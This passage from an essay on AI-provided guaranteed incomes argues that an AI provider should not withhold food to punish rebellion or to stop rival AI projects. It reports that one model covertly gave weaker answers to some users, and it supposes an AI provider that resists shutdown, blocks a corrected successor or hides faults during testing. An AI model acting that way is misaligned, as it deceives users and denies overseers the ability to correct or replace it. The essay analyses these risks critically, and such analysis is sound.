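Four dissenting judges thought the law plainly punished Nestor for his past politics. In "The New Property", Reich compared this treatment of benefits to feudalism, under which a tenant held land only while he stayed loyal to his lord. *Flemming* is a more worrying precedent for recipients of a guaranteed minimum, because Nestor had contributed for decades and many of them would never have contributed. However, the ruling depended on Nestor's deportation, and it doesn't establish that a government could starve a resident for supporting the wrong party.

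### The case for protecting the supply

The provider has a serious argument for some version of clause C, since a community may surely protect the system that feeds it. In an economy with one system of farms, power stations and clinics, a few saboteurs could shut down refrigeration and heating for two weeks in winter, and thousands of people who had nothing to do with the dispute might die. The victims would be other recipients, many of them old or ill, so the provider can say that it is defending them as well as itself.

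The provider can add that the usual penalties work badly here. People who have no income beyond the minimum can't pay large fines, and imprisoning them requires police, guards and cells. Stopping the supply is quick and cheap, and requires no force. The provider can also appeal to reciprocity, since it seems odd for someone who tries to destroy everyone else's food to demand a share of it.

If the provider is an AI with interests of its own, it has a further reason to demand no rebellion, because shutting it down might be something like killing it. Asking people not to kill whoever feeds them doesn't seem tyrannical, but this reason doesn't justify clause C. A farmer's right to legal protection from murder doesn't entitle him to remain the only farmer. Similarly, people could replace an AI without destroying it, for example by storing its software unchanged, as Anthropic has promised to do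 with its publicly released models.

These arguments justify a society in forbidding sabotage, guarding the control rooms, arresting and imprisoning anyone who attacks them, and using force in an emergency. But the provider still has to explain why it should be allowed to stop anyone's food.

### From punishing rebels to starving them

Once the police have arrested a saboteur, he can't reach the power station, so starving him in his cell would not protect it. While he is still at large, stopping his rations will hurt him only if nobody shares food with him. His mother probably will share hers, and his friends may too. To make the cut effective, the provider would have to reduce their food as well or punish them for sharing, so a penalty that begins with one guilty man tends to spread to people who have done nothing.

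Cutting off someone's subsistence also depends on force, even if no officer touches her. People who live on a guaranteed minimum can't gather food elsewhere, because others own the fields and warehouses, and guards or machines will stop anyone who tries to take the food.

Countries already feed prisoners who have done worse than rebel. Under the Nelson Mandela Rules, the United Nations standard for prisons, prisons must provide nutritious food and may not reduce a prisoner's diet as punishment. The rules are not a binding treaty, and prisons have often broken them. Arkansas used to feed men in punishment cells a paste called "grue" that supplied fewer than 1,000 calories a day. In *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), the US Supreme Court said that such conditions might be tolerable for a few days but would be intolerably cruel for weeks or months. Even this weaker standard would rule out clause C, under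 which the food stops indefinitely.

The law of war is stricter, even though it deals with enemies. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, an army must give prisoners of war enough food to keep them healthy and prevent weight loss, and may not impose collective disciplinary measures affecting food. It may punish a prisoner who breaks the rules, for instance with a fine, extra duties or confinement. The Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, forbids cutting internees' rations as discipline.

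The Fourth Convention also covers people living under occupation, whose position is closer to that of the provider's recipients. An occupying army must ensure, as far as its means allow, that the population has food and medical supplies, and must bring in food if local supplies are inadequate. It may not punish anyone for an offence they did not personally commit. An older treaty, the Hague Regulations of 1907, forbids an occupier to make the inhabitants swear allegiance to it, a demand very similar to the one in Clause C.

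The governments that drafted these rules had sabotage in mind. An occupier may detain a suspected saboteur and cut off his communication with the outside world, but must still treat him humanely and give him a fair trial. In some circumstances, the Fourth Convention allows the occupier to execute someone for serious sabotage of its military installations. But the occupier may not respond by withholding food from the saboteur's village, because that would starve everyone who eats with the rebel and let whoever controls the food rule the whole population.

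The one exception is armed rebellion. An army may besiege enemy fighters and cut off their supplies, but it may not use starvation as a weapon against civilians. By analogy, a provider would not have to send meals to an armed band that had seized one of its power stations. It would have to feed them once they surrendered, and keep feeding their families throughout.

An occupier owes people food even if it entered the territory in a just war of self-defence, because it controls a place where people can no longer look after themselves. A provider that isn't an army and never conquered anyone could still have the same duty, since controlling the whole food supply gives it at least as much control as an occupier has. It would be strange if people had a weaker claim to food in peacetime than they would have against an enemy.

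### Locke on starving people into obedience

John Locke considered almost exactly this arrangement in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He was answering Robert Filmer, who had argued that God gave the whole world to Adam and that kings inherited Adam's authority. Locke supposed that one man did own everything and could refuse food to anyone who would not accept him as sovereign. He replied that people in extreme need have a right to the surplus of those who have plenty. An owner who exploits that need to make someone his vassal acts no more justly than a strong man who seizes a weaker one and "with a dagger at his throat offer[s] him death or slavery".

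Locke then concedes that if a poor man did submit, the rich man's authority would come from the poor man's consent and not from owning the land. This could help the provider, because it seems to treat a promise made to avoid starving as binding. But in the Second Treatise Locke denies that anyone can agree to another person's absolute and arbitrary power, because nobody has such power over his own life to give away. By that standard, a promise to obey whatever the provider decides would not be binding, though a promise to follow reasonable safety rules might be.

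Locke also defended resistance in the second treatise. He thought people give government its power in trust, to protect their lives, liberty and property. Rulers who use it to destroy those things have broken the trust, and people may remove them. Critics said this would encourage constant revolt. Locke answered that people put up with many mistakes and usually revolt only after a long series of abuses. He also thought a ruler who knew people might resist would have more reason to behave well.

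### Who decides what counts as rebellion

Suppose the provider promises each adult 2,200 calories a day but starts delivering 1,700. When the residents complain, it tells them the scales are accurate. They publish their own measurements, ask a court to order a full ration and, when nothing changes, campaign for another operator. Under clause C, the provider can treat the publication as disobedience, the lawsuit as an attempt to control it and the campaign as an attempt to replace it. Any of these steps could lead the provider to cut off the 1,700 calories the residents still receive.

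Clause C makes the rest of the guarantee unenforceable. Even if the provider promised excellent food, private medical records and a right of appeal, people could not insist on any of them without breaking the clause. It is worse than its individual penalties suggest because it forbids people from campaigning against bad terms, which they could still do under a bad work requirement in clause B. It also removes most of people's bargaining power if the provider later wants to give them less.

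Immanuel Kant made a strong objection to Locke. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he denied that a people can have a legal right to resist its sovereign, because someone would then have to judge between them, and that judge would be the real sovereign. The provider could likewise argue that every legal order needs a final authority, so if its own decisions aren't final, somebody else's must be.

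Kant is right that a constitution can't easily license its own overthrow, although Germany's Basic Law comes close by giving Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order if no other remedy is available. But his argument doesn't support clause C. People can accept a court's final decision in a particular case while remaining free to criticise it, elect legislators who will change the law and, through them, eventually replace the judges. The provider wants the final say on whether anyone may ever remove its authority. Kant also defended the freedom to criticise a ruler in print, which clause C would not allow.

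Some democracies restrict people who want to destroy the system. In January 2024, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court excluded a far-right party, Die Heimat, from public party funding for six years because it aimed to abolish the free democratic order. The provider might compare this to clause C, but the German government had to prove its case before independent judges, and the party lost a subsidy for political work. Its members can still claim the same basic benefits as everyone else.

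### Sabotage, protest and replacement

The word "stop" in clause C covers everything from bombing to voting. These acts threaten the supply to very different degrees, and a fair legal system would treat them differently.

| Conduct | Danger to the supply | A fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing up a power station | Severe and immediate | Arrest, trial and prison, with meals |
| Breaking into the control system to shut it down | Possibly severe | The same, though the court should hear evidence that the system was itself about to cause grave harm |
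| Blocking a depot gate for an afternoon | Slight, unless medicines are delayed | Clear the gate and perhaps impose a small fine |
| Publishing criticism or refusing to praise the provider | None | No penalty |
| Voting to shut the provider down | Severe if nothing replaces it | Count the votes, and arrange another supply before the shutdown |
| Replacing the provider by a lawful decision | Some risk during the handover | Require the provider to cooperate |

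Voting for a shutdown is the hardest of these cases. A majority with savings and gardens could vote to switch off a system that keeps the minority alive, and the minority would be right to object. A constitution could therefore require notice and a working substitute before any shutdown. This would protect the minority without punishing anyone for how they voted. But if the AI has become dangerous, waiting for a perfect substitute could be worse than a period of rationing. The rule would therefore need an emergency exception, and someone other than the provider would have to decide when it applied.

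A provider might offer a narrower clause C that drops the demand for obedience and stops a person's supply only after an independent court has convicted him of violent sabotage. This would protect critics and voters, and would be far better than the original. But it would still starve a person whom the state could hold safely in prison, and his children might go hungry too. If people receive comforts beyond the minimum, a court could take some of those as a fine instead.

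The provider may still need some rules to deliver the supply. For example, it can bar a man from the depot for attacking staff, provided it sends his food another way. Ordinary criminal law can deal with sabotage without withholding anyone's food. Clause C adds the power to starve people for disobedience, and no provider has a good claim to that power.

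## Could a ban on building rival AI be a fair condition?

Clause D forbids people from building or funding a rival AI. A provider has a much stronger case for it than for clause C, because a town that trains its own system may lose control of it and endanger people who had no part in the project. But that system might also be the town's only way to stop depending on the provider.

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an AI that exists only to enforce such a ban. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises this "Gatekeeper" as a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that prevents anyone from creating another one and otherwise interferes as little as it can. People have plenty of helper robots, each slightly less intelligent than a person, but technology never advances further. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human surveillance state enforces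 the ban instead.

When someone starts building a superintelligence, the Gatekeeper stops the project and leaves everything else alone. It doesn't supply anyone's food, so it can't withhold it. Clause D has the same aim, but it also threatens to withhold food from everyone who might take part in such a project.

### The case for allowing only one

The law usually lets people take risks and makes them pay for the harm they cause. That approach doesn't work for a badly designed superintelligence, because it could kill people everywhere and leave nobody able to punish its makers or repair the damage.

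The danger grows with the number of projects. Suppose each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With a hundred projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Competition could also make each project more dangerous. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, report that researchers worry developers in a crowded market will cut back on safety testing to release products sooner. They add that a capable system may be practically impossible to recall once it has spread widely.

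A right to leave the provider doesn't include a right to risk other people's lives. A town may disconnect from the electricity grid, but it may not replace it with an unsafe nuclear reactor. If the provider's AI is safe and nobody knows how to make a second one safe, even people who dislike the provider have reason to want a ban on building rival AI.

### The case against a monopoly

The ban in clause D also removes the best check on the provider. Without comparable AI, people may be unable to tell whether the provider's system is safe, whether its warnings about rivals are true, or whether it could give them more. The provider also benefits from exaggerating the danger of competitors.

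The same arithmetic applies to a permanent monopoly. If there is a 1% chance each year that the provider breaks down, turns on people or falls under a tyrant's control, the chance of this happening within a century is again 63%. If it did happen, people would have no other provider, because clause D has kept anyone else from building a substitute. In the meantime, they would also lack the bargaining power that a system of their own would give them.

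These percentages are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. The safety case for a ban is strongest when there would otherwise be many hurried projects, while a total, permanent ban is most open to the objection about monopoly. Three closely supervised projects would carry a combined risk of about 3% on the first assumption, and if one failed without causing a catastrophe, the other two could still feed people. Someone who thinks each project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster would reject all three, but she should also object to the provider's own project.

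### Bargains over dangerous technology

Governments have traded benefits for restraint on nuclear weapons. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar trade for AI. AI companies already forbid customers from using their services to build competing models.

| Arrangement | What one side offers | What the other side gives up | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Peaceful nuclear technology | Nuclear weapons | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Loss of assistance, and a report to the UN Security Council |
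| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Fuel oil and two reactors | North Korea's plutonium programme | The IAEA | No set penalty; in practice the oil stopped |
| Chips for Peace, a proposal | A share in the benefits of AI | Unregulated development of the most advanced AI | International inspectors, other members and their intelligence services | Expulsion, and no more advanced chips or AI software |
| AI companies' terms of service | Use of a commercial AI | Using it to build a competitor | The company | Suspension or loss of the account |
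| Clause D | Food, housing, energy and medical care | Building or funding any rival AI | The provider | Loss of everything supplied |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, and all other members promise never to acquire one. Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members to share equipment, materials and knowledge if they can. Nearly every country has joined. Many of them either never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one, so it's hard to know how much the offer of technology mattered. A member that loses nuclear assistance can still burn coal and grow wheat, so the penalty is very different from the one in clause D.

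The Agreed Framework came closer to people's basic needs. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle the reactors and the reprocessing plant that could have given it plutonium for bombs. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two reactors less suited to making weapons, by a target date of 2003, and the United States would arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. Both sides fell short. Oil shipments often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to the bomb. The consortium stopped the oil, and by January 2003 North Korea had expelled the inspectors, announced that it was restarting its reactor and declared that it was leaving the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

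The plutonium freeze had held for eight years while inspectors were present and the oil arrived. Suspending the oil punished North Korea for cheating, but it also removed one of the country's few reasons to keep letting the inspectors in. Clause D has a similar weakness, because a town that has already lost its food has nothing more to lose by finishing its AI and now needs it urgently.

In February 2012 the two governments tried again, this time with food involved. North Korea announced a halt to nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its main site, while the United States prepared to send 240,000 tons of food, mainly for young children and pregnant women. American officials had long said they did not tie food aid to politics, but they called off the shipment when North Korea launched a rocket in April. They had some reason to doubt that a government that had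 just broken its word would let them monitor who got the food, though the children who would have eaten it had no say over the launch.

### Sharing the benefits of AI in return for restraint

O'Keefe, a lawyer formerly at OpenAI, wants the United States and its allies to use their control over advanced chips to organise a similar bargain. Members would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members. He sees the benefits partly as compensation for the restrictions, and thinks the countries that receive the benefits should take the lead in designing them.

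In 2024, expulsion from such a group would have meant losing access to useful technology. In the country with the four clauses, AI runs the farms and clinics, so a state that lost its AI software could also lose its food supply. The penalty would become far harsher as people came to depend on AI, even if the agreement did not change.

O'Keefe worries that a country could break the agreement and keep the chips or models it had received. He therefore wants benefits that help the recipient without making it easier for it to break the agreement. Food and medical care meet this requirement especially well because they can't be used to train an AI. If a provider has to make some benefits conditional, it should start with advanced chips and keep subsistence unconditional.

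Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries whose regulation an international agency has certified could import the most advanced chips. This ties the penalty to the danger. He argues that the chips would be easier to control than nuclear materials, because many of the steps in making them depend on just one to three companies in the world. But he admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or ways of spreading the work over many sites, let developers manage without giant data centres.

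Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing AI's benefits across borders. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster, and some want those countries to be able to develop and govern AI for themselves. Governments that lead in AI may also want allies, customers or support for safety rules. A condition like clause D might serve those governments' aims, but it would defeat the aim of helping poorer countries develop and govern their own AI. Dennis and colleagues cite restrictions on developing competing models as an example of a condition that could keep a country from building its own technological capabilities.

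They also describe how an arrangement that starts well could become coercive. A country could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services, and the government that controls the AI could threaten to withdraw it unless the country changes some policy. They add that even sincere safety rules can entrench inequality, and cite the growing resentment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty among countries without nuclear weapons.

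But sharing the benefits of AI could make a ban easier to keep. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries would have less reason to race for powerful AI if they expected a good share of the benefits even after losing. Sharing the technology itself might have the opposite effect, because a country that is catching up may decide it can win. Promising a share of the benefits works only if countries believe the promise. People who know that the provider can cut them off have a reason to build a rival in secret, so a secure guaranteed minimum would probably prevent more rivals than a conditional one.

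### What AI companies' terms forbid now

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* barred customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid consumers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained a similar ban for developers in April 2025.

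These bans are much narrower than clause D because they cover only what people build with the company's own product. A town that trained a model without using Claude or ChatGPT would break neither company's terms, and a customer who broke them would lose an account. Anthropic may also end a commercial contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, even if the customer has followed the rules. That is normal between businesses, but a food supply offered on those terms would not be guaranteed.

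The company also decides whether a customer has broken the ban. Anthropic may suspend a customer it "reasonably believes" has done so, and disputes go to private arbitration. OpenAI's users can appeal to its own support team, and most disputes outside Europe also go to arbitration unless the user opts out in time. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the company must act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, and users can go to their local courts. The ban has the same wording in Europe and elsewhere, so the extra protection presumably comes from European consumer law.

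Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives safety and commercial reasons for the restriction. A model trained on Claude's answers would lack Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic could not monitor its use. Anthropic also does not want customers to use its investment to build direct competitors. It lets them train summarisation and search tools, for example, but not general-purpose chatbots.

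In June 2026, Anthropic began enforcing the ban inside a new model, Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, Anthropic's description of the model's risks and safeguards. When a user asked for help developing the most advanced language models, Fable would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers were furious, and that Anthropic soon made the restriction visible and apologised. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere, which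 would widen the gap between it and everyone else.

In the revised system card, Anthropic says it was worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar dangers without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that the limits protected an American and allied lead in chips. The company had by then defended restrictions on rivals on grounds of safety, its own business and national advantage. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may refuse to help its competitors even if its motives are partly commercial.

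That is a reasonable view of a company whose customers can go elsewhere. Anthropic describes such restrictions as standard across the industry, so those customers have fewer choices, but they can still use freely downloadable models. The defence doesn't apply to a sole provider of food. The provider's mixed motives would matter much more, because no competitor could expose a false claim about safety. If it enforced clause D in secret, as Anthropic briefly enforced its own ban, a household could not appeal against a penalty it didn't know about.

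### A ban that creates a debt

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick offers a way to accept a ban and still reject the threat behind clause D. He imagines a place without a government, where people hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate the area, but a few people refuse to join and keep punishing anyone they believe has wronged them. Their methods are unreliable, so they might punish the innocent. Nozick thinks the dominant agency may forbid them to use these methods against its clients.

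The ban leaves the independents less able to defend themselves, although they may never have hurt an innocent person. Nozick therefore argues that the agency must compensate them, usually most cheaply by protecting them too. It may charge them only what they would have spent protecting themselves. His principle of compensation applies when people forbid someone an ordinary and important activity because it is too risky when he does it. For example, if a society bars a man with epilepsy from driving, it should cover the extra cost of his taxis.

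The provider may stop a town from building its own AI if it has good reason to think the AI would be dangerous. But the town then loses a means of feeding itself for the sake of everyone's safety, and on Nozick's principle the provider owes it a replacement. The guaranteed minimum would be compensation for the ban rather than a reward for obeying it.

If inspectors find a secret AI project and shut it down, the town again has no AI of its own, so the provider still owes it food. If the provider stopped the food, it would be enforcing the ban without compensating the town, and it would lose its justification for the ban. It would owe less only if the town were allowed to keep a safe system and could live on what that system produced.

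### Objections to the debt

The debt may be too small to live on. If the town's AI would have raised what the household can earn from 10 a week to 60, the ban costs the household 50 a week. But if the project had only a one-in-five chance of working, the expected loss is 10 a week, far less than the 120 the supply is worth. A town that could never have built an AI would have lost almost nothing. Nozick, who opposed redistributive taxation, might accept this result. Anyone who thinks people have a right to subsistence will have to base the rest of the guaranteed minimum on that right.

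Nozick also excludes some activities from his principle. Nobody has to compensate a man for forbidding him to play Russian roulette on other people, and the provider could argue that the same applies to training a superintelligence. That may be true of the most dangerous projects. But clause D covers every rival AI, including one that only runs greenhouses, and feeding oneself is an ordinary and important activity.

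Some libertarians reject the argument outright. The economist Murray Rothbard replied in 1977 that people may not forbid an action merely because it is risky, and that nobody could work out the right compensation, such as how much an agency would owe a committed anarchist who hates living under it. His first objection goes too far if a single mistake could kill everyone. His second is harder to answer, especially if the provider calculates how much it owes.

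In Nozick's account, everyone has the same right to forbid risky methods, and the dominant agency differs only in having the power to enforce it. The public may therefore forbid the provider's own AI if it is too dangerous, even if the provider built it first.

Food also can't fully make up for the exit option that clause D takes away. The man who may not drive can choose between taxi companies, but he would be much worse off if the people who took his licence owned the only one and could refuse to carry him. To compensate people fully, the provider would have to give them some other security against being cut off, such as a share in owning or controlling the AI.

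### The ban as a general law

A legislature could forbid dangerous AI projects by ordinary law, as it forbids sabotage, without cutting off anyone's food. It could require developers to register large data centres and let inspectors examine them. If a town broke the law, officials could remove its chips or disconnect its data centre.

The provider needs much of the same information to enforce clause D, since it has to find out who is building a rival before it can punish them. Once it knows, stopping the project directly is quicker and more reliable than cutting off the town's food and waiting for people to give up, because the data centre would keep running while they went hungry.

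The provider could reply that a severe penalty deters people even when few are caught, so clause D would require less surveillance. This is its best argument for using food as the penalty, and it would matter most if better algorithms let people train a dangerous AI at home. Inspectors might then have to search every house, as in Tegmark's "1984". But the threat would be least effective against the people who most need to be stopped. Someone who expects to control a superintelligence within a month can store enough food to last until then. Ordinary households would be much more frightened, and might avoid even buying a foreign subscription or voting for a public research project.

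No police force can simply enter a foreign state and close its data centres. Other countries could still deny such a state chips, cut off its access to foreign computing and, in an extreme case, use force against the data centres. The UN sanctions on North Korea target weapons, fuel, trade and finance, and are not meant to block food or medicine. Aid organisations have complained of long delays in getting exemptions, so even sanctions of this kind need monitoring.

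### Whom the ban binds, who judges and when it ends

If new superintelligences are dangerous, the provider's next one is dangerous too. It might have different goals from the present system or hide its faults during testing. A ban based on safety must therefore apply the same tests to the provider's successor systems as to a town's project. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model because its five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons.

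If an AI is the provider, it might treat a safer replacement as a rival. Engineers who found a flaw and trained a corrected version would then break clause D, and the ban would protect a dangerous system from the people trying to fix it. Tegmark's Gatekeeper has the same problem, since any mistake its designers made could last forever.

The law also has to define a rival by the danger it poses. Clause D, read literally, forbids a system that runs a town's greenhouses because it competes with the provider, even though it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The clause may also allow a small model that designs deadly viruses and might kill millions of people, because that model doesn't take the provider's customers. An independent body should decide which systems are too dangerous, and it would need access to the provider's models to apply the same standard to them. It would also need its own experts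 and computers so that it doesn't have to rely on the provider's AI to assess the provider's competitors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to bargain over its renewal. A ban on rival AI could instead expire every five years unless a legislature renewed it after hearing new evidence. By then, people might know how to build such systems safely, or have learned that the danger was worse than they thought. The provider should have no vote on renewal. The law could let a court extend the ban for a few months so that a political deadlock doesn't set off a race.

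A ban that met these requirements could be fair, even though it would limit people's freedom and close off one route to independence. Clause D meets none of them, and fixing its definition, its judge and its duration would still leave people's food under threat. A defender could say that even a slightly lower risk of extinction is worth that threat. Perhaps in some emergency withholding food would be the only way to stop a project that was about to kill everyone. That could excuse doing it then, but it wouldn't make the threat a fair condition for feeding people in ordinary years.

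## What arrangements would keep a guaranteed minimum from being used as leverage?

Even if everyone agrees that a condition is unfair, a household that loses its food because of it still needs somebody to restore the supply within days. One can therefore compare remedies by asking who can stop the supply, how quickly they can do so, and who could prevent them.

### Control of the capital

Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, rank proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the machines and companies that produce income.

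Philanthropy gives its recipients no control. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who value one another's cooperation and cooperate only with owners who make a yearly gift to everyone else. The custom could collapse if the owners renegotiated it, and the people living on the gifts would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

Under a basic income, people can at least elect politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state shares, so it can vote at company meetings and collect dividends wherever the company moves. In both cases the money still passes through a government, which can keep some of it.

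### The Alaska dividend

Altman's model for a public stake in AI is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the fund, and the state cannot spend the principal without amending the constitution. Since 1982, the state has also paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, with no means test or work requirement. A formula in state law sets the total payout at about half of the fund's average annual income over five years.

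The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) describes how the state cut its dividend when it ran short of money. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker used his veto to reduce this to $695.65 million. Legislators met in July but didn't vote to override him. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

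Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to dedicate the fund's earnings to dividends permanently, safe from a veto. The judges disagreed, holding that the amendment protected money going into the fund but not money coming out. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to earmark revenue, because its framers wanted later legislatures and governors to be free to decide how to spend it. Without another amendment, the judges wrote, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" (quoted by infonews.ca).

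The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the governor's veto on 25 August 2017, fourteen months after he issued it (Alaska Department of Law, *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017). Even if the senator had won, anyone who needed the money for food in 2016 would already have gone hungry.

The dividend has not recovered. For 2026 the formula would have paid about $3,650 a person, but legislators settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, the lowest ever after inflation. A much larger payment would have meant drawing on a reserve, which takes a three-quarters vote in each chamber. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the state began paying nearly 600,000 people in October. Keithley, who campaigns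 for a larger dividend, puts the formula's figure at roughly $3,900 in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) and calculates that the state withheld about $1.8 billion.

Alaska's elected legislators reduced everyone's payment and spent more on schools and other services, which is normal in a democracy. They did not cut anyone's payment for disobedience. But an unconditional payment may not be secure, and a politician who can halve it can also offer to restore it in return for votes.

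Alaska's governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, plans to seek an amendment on the fund and has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider compromise, according to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026). How well the dividend was protected would depend heavily on the wording. A version of an earlier Kreiss-Tomkins proposal, which a House committee took up in 2022, would have required legislators to pay dividends under a formula set in law, but they could still have cut the dividend by changing that formula. Keithley wants the constitution itself to reserve half of each year's withdrawal for residents. From 2028 to 2036, this would pay on average about 29% less than residents are due under the present formula, but legislators could not take it away in an ordinary budget.

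### Shares and switches

People could avoid some of this risk by owning capital themselves. Under universal basic capital, the government gives each person shares, perhaps in an index fund or in AI companies, and the dividends go straight to the owner. The law might restrict sales so that everyone keeps some shares. Trammell and Ho point out that individual ownership doesn't always give people more control, because a public fund that used its votes aggressively could influence companies more than millions of small shareholders acting separately.

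Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might not simply pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. People who are used to living on wages may save too little, and the state may be able to manage investments more cheaply. Widespread ownership also protects people other than the owners, since someone who owned most of the country's autonomous drones could threaten everyone.

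Shares are worth something only while property law works. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that human shareholdings and a tax-funded basic income both depend on AIs having reasons to respect existing laws and contracts. In *On owning galaxies*, Lermen thinks it unimaginative to expect that people will one day trade AI shares for galaxies. A commenter on that essay conceded that property rights might not survive, but argued that their survival was one possibility worth planning for. For example, an AI might follow its company's instructions, which needn't include redistributing everyone's wealth.

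The last category in the taxonomy is physical control, in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment with a switch to quickly redirect, disable or destroy it. People could then switch off machines as striking workers once withdrew their labour. Trammell and Ho admit the idea may sound "cartoonish", and that putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They include it mainly to show what very strong control would look like.

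If households owned half of the country's machines and 30% of them went on strike, output would fall by 15%. In the earlier bargaining example, this was enough leverage to make a good outcome possible. But the provider could build all its new machines without switches. Once the total stock had grown tenfold, the same strike would reduce output by only 1.5%.

Anyone who stole or faked a switch's commands could also shut down the pumps and refrigerators that keep people alive, and a small group of owners could threaten to do so unless their neighbours met their demands. A switch that diverts a machine's output to its owner would be much safer than one that destroys the machine, but nobody should put either kind in a hospital.

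Trammell and Ho aren't certain that people need such strong guarantees. They think it may be "too fatalistic" to assume that support will end when human labour loses its value. Today, if one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others help pay for a legal system that makes him comply, and this could continue in an automated economy. Still, they understand why people might want a firmer guarantee than one that depends on the wealthy making one another pay taxes.

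### Other suppliers and food in store

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers an extreme scenario in which a few AI companies control much of the world economy. These companies could hurt a country, or a firm they disliked, by denying it access to critical applications. Carvalho sees competition policy as one of the main remedies.

Having several suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to starve a household, but only if the others could take over. If three companies each fed a third of the country and one stopped, the other two would each have to increase their output by half. Somebody would have to pay them to keep that capacity idle in ordinary years. Companies that ran the same AI model or drew power from the same grid might stop together. Suppliers might also share a list of troublesome customers, so a regulator would need the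 power to make each company accept anyone another had dropped.

These companies wouldn't all need the most advanced AI. A modest system can run a greenhouse, so a country could have several food suppliers without multiplying the dangerous projects that clause D is supposed to prevent. But companies that don't need human labour will compete for customers only while people have money to spend or a government that can pay on their behalf.

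Stored food protects people more simply, by giving them time. At 2,200 calories a day, a person needs about 57 kilograms of rice or flour for ninety days, and 20 million adults need about 1.1 million tonnes. A country could store that much, but ninety days of electricity would be much harder to store, and some medicines spoil.

A store also runs out, so a patient provider could wait ninety days and repeat its demand. Farms, wells and solar panels could supply some people indefinitely. Trammell and Ho mention family farms as a possible purchase for people with a basic income, because owners would have more tangible control over a farm than over shares. Growing food this way may cost more than buying it from the provider, but a country could treat the extra cost as insurance.

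Reserves and farms help only if people can hold on to them. The US army took the Sioux's horses and weapons, and a provider with enough drones could take a warehouse of reserves just as easily. It could also buy up the land and water around the farms.

### Courts and notice periods

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but the dividend depends on political decisions each year. A country could give a guaranteed minimum stronger constitutional protection than Alaska gives the dividend, including the right to a hearing and the limits on cuts that courts have already developed. Judges would need to be able to order within days that deliveries continue, and engineers independent of the provider would need to be able to carry out the order.

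Courts are too slow for some disputes. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers agreements that AI systems would arbitrate and enforce where ordinary contract law is unclear. An AI arbiter could rule in seconds, but people would need good reason to believe it was independent of the provider, so a copy of the provider's own model would be a poor choice.

The law could also require a year's notice before any change in terms. The provider could break a promise of notice along with the rest of the agreement, so it would be safer to make the provider pay a year in advance into an account controlled by independent trustees. If it then stopped paying, people would keep receiving money for another year, though they would still need someone willing to sell them food.

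People could use a year's notice to plant crops or bring in another supplier, but an AI whose abilities were growing quickly might use that year to make itself impossible to stop. The notice period should therefore bind the provider but leave people free to act sooner.

### Access to productive tools

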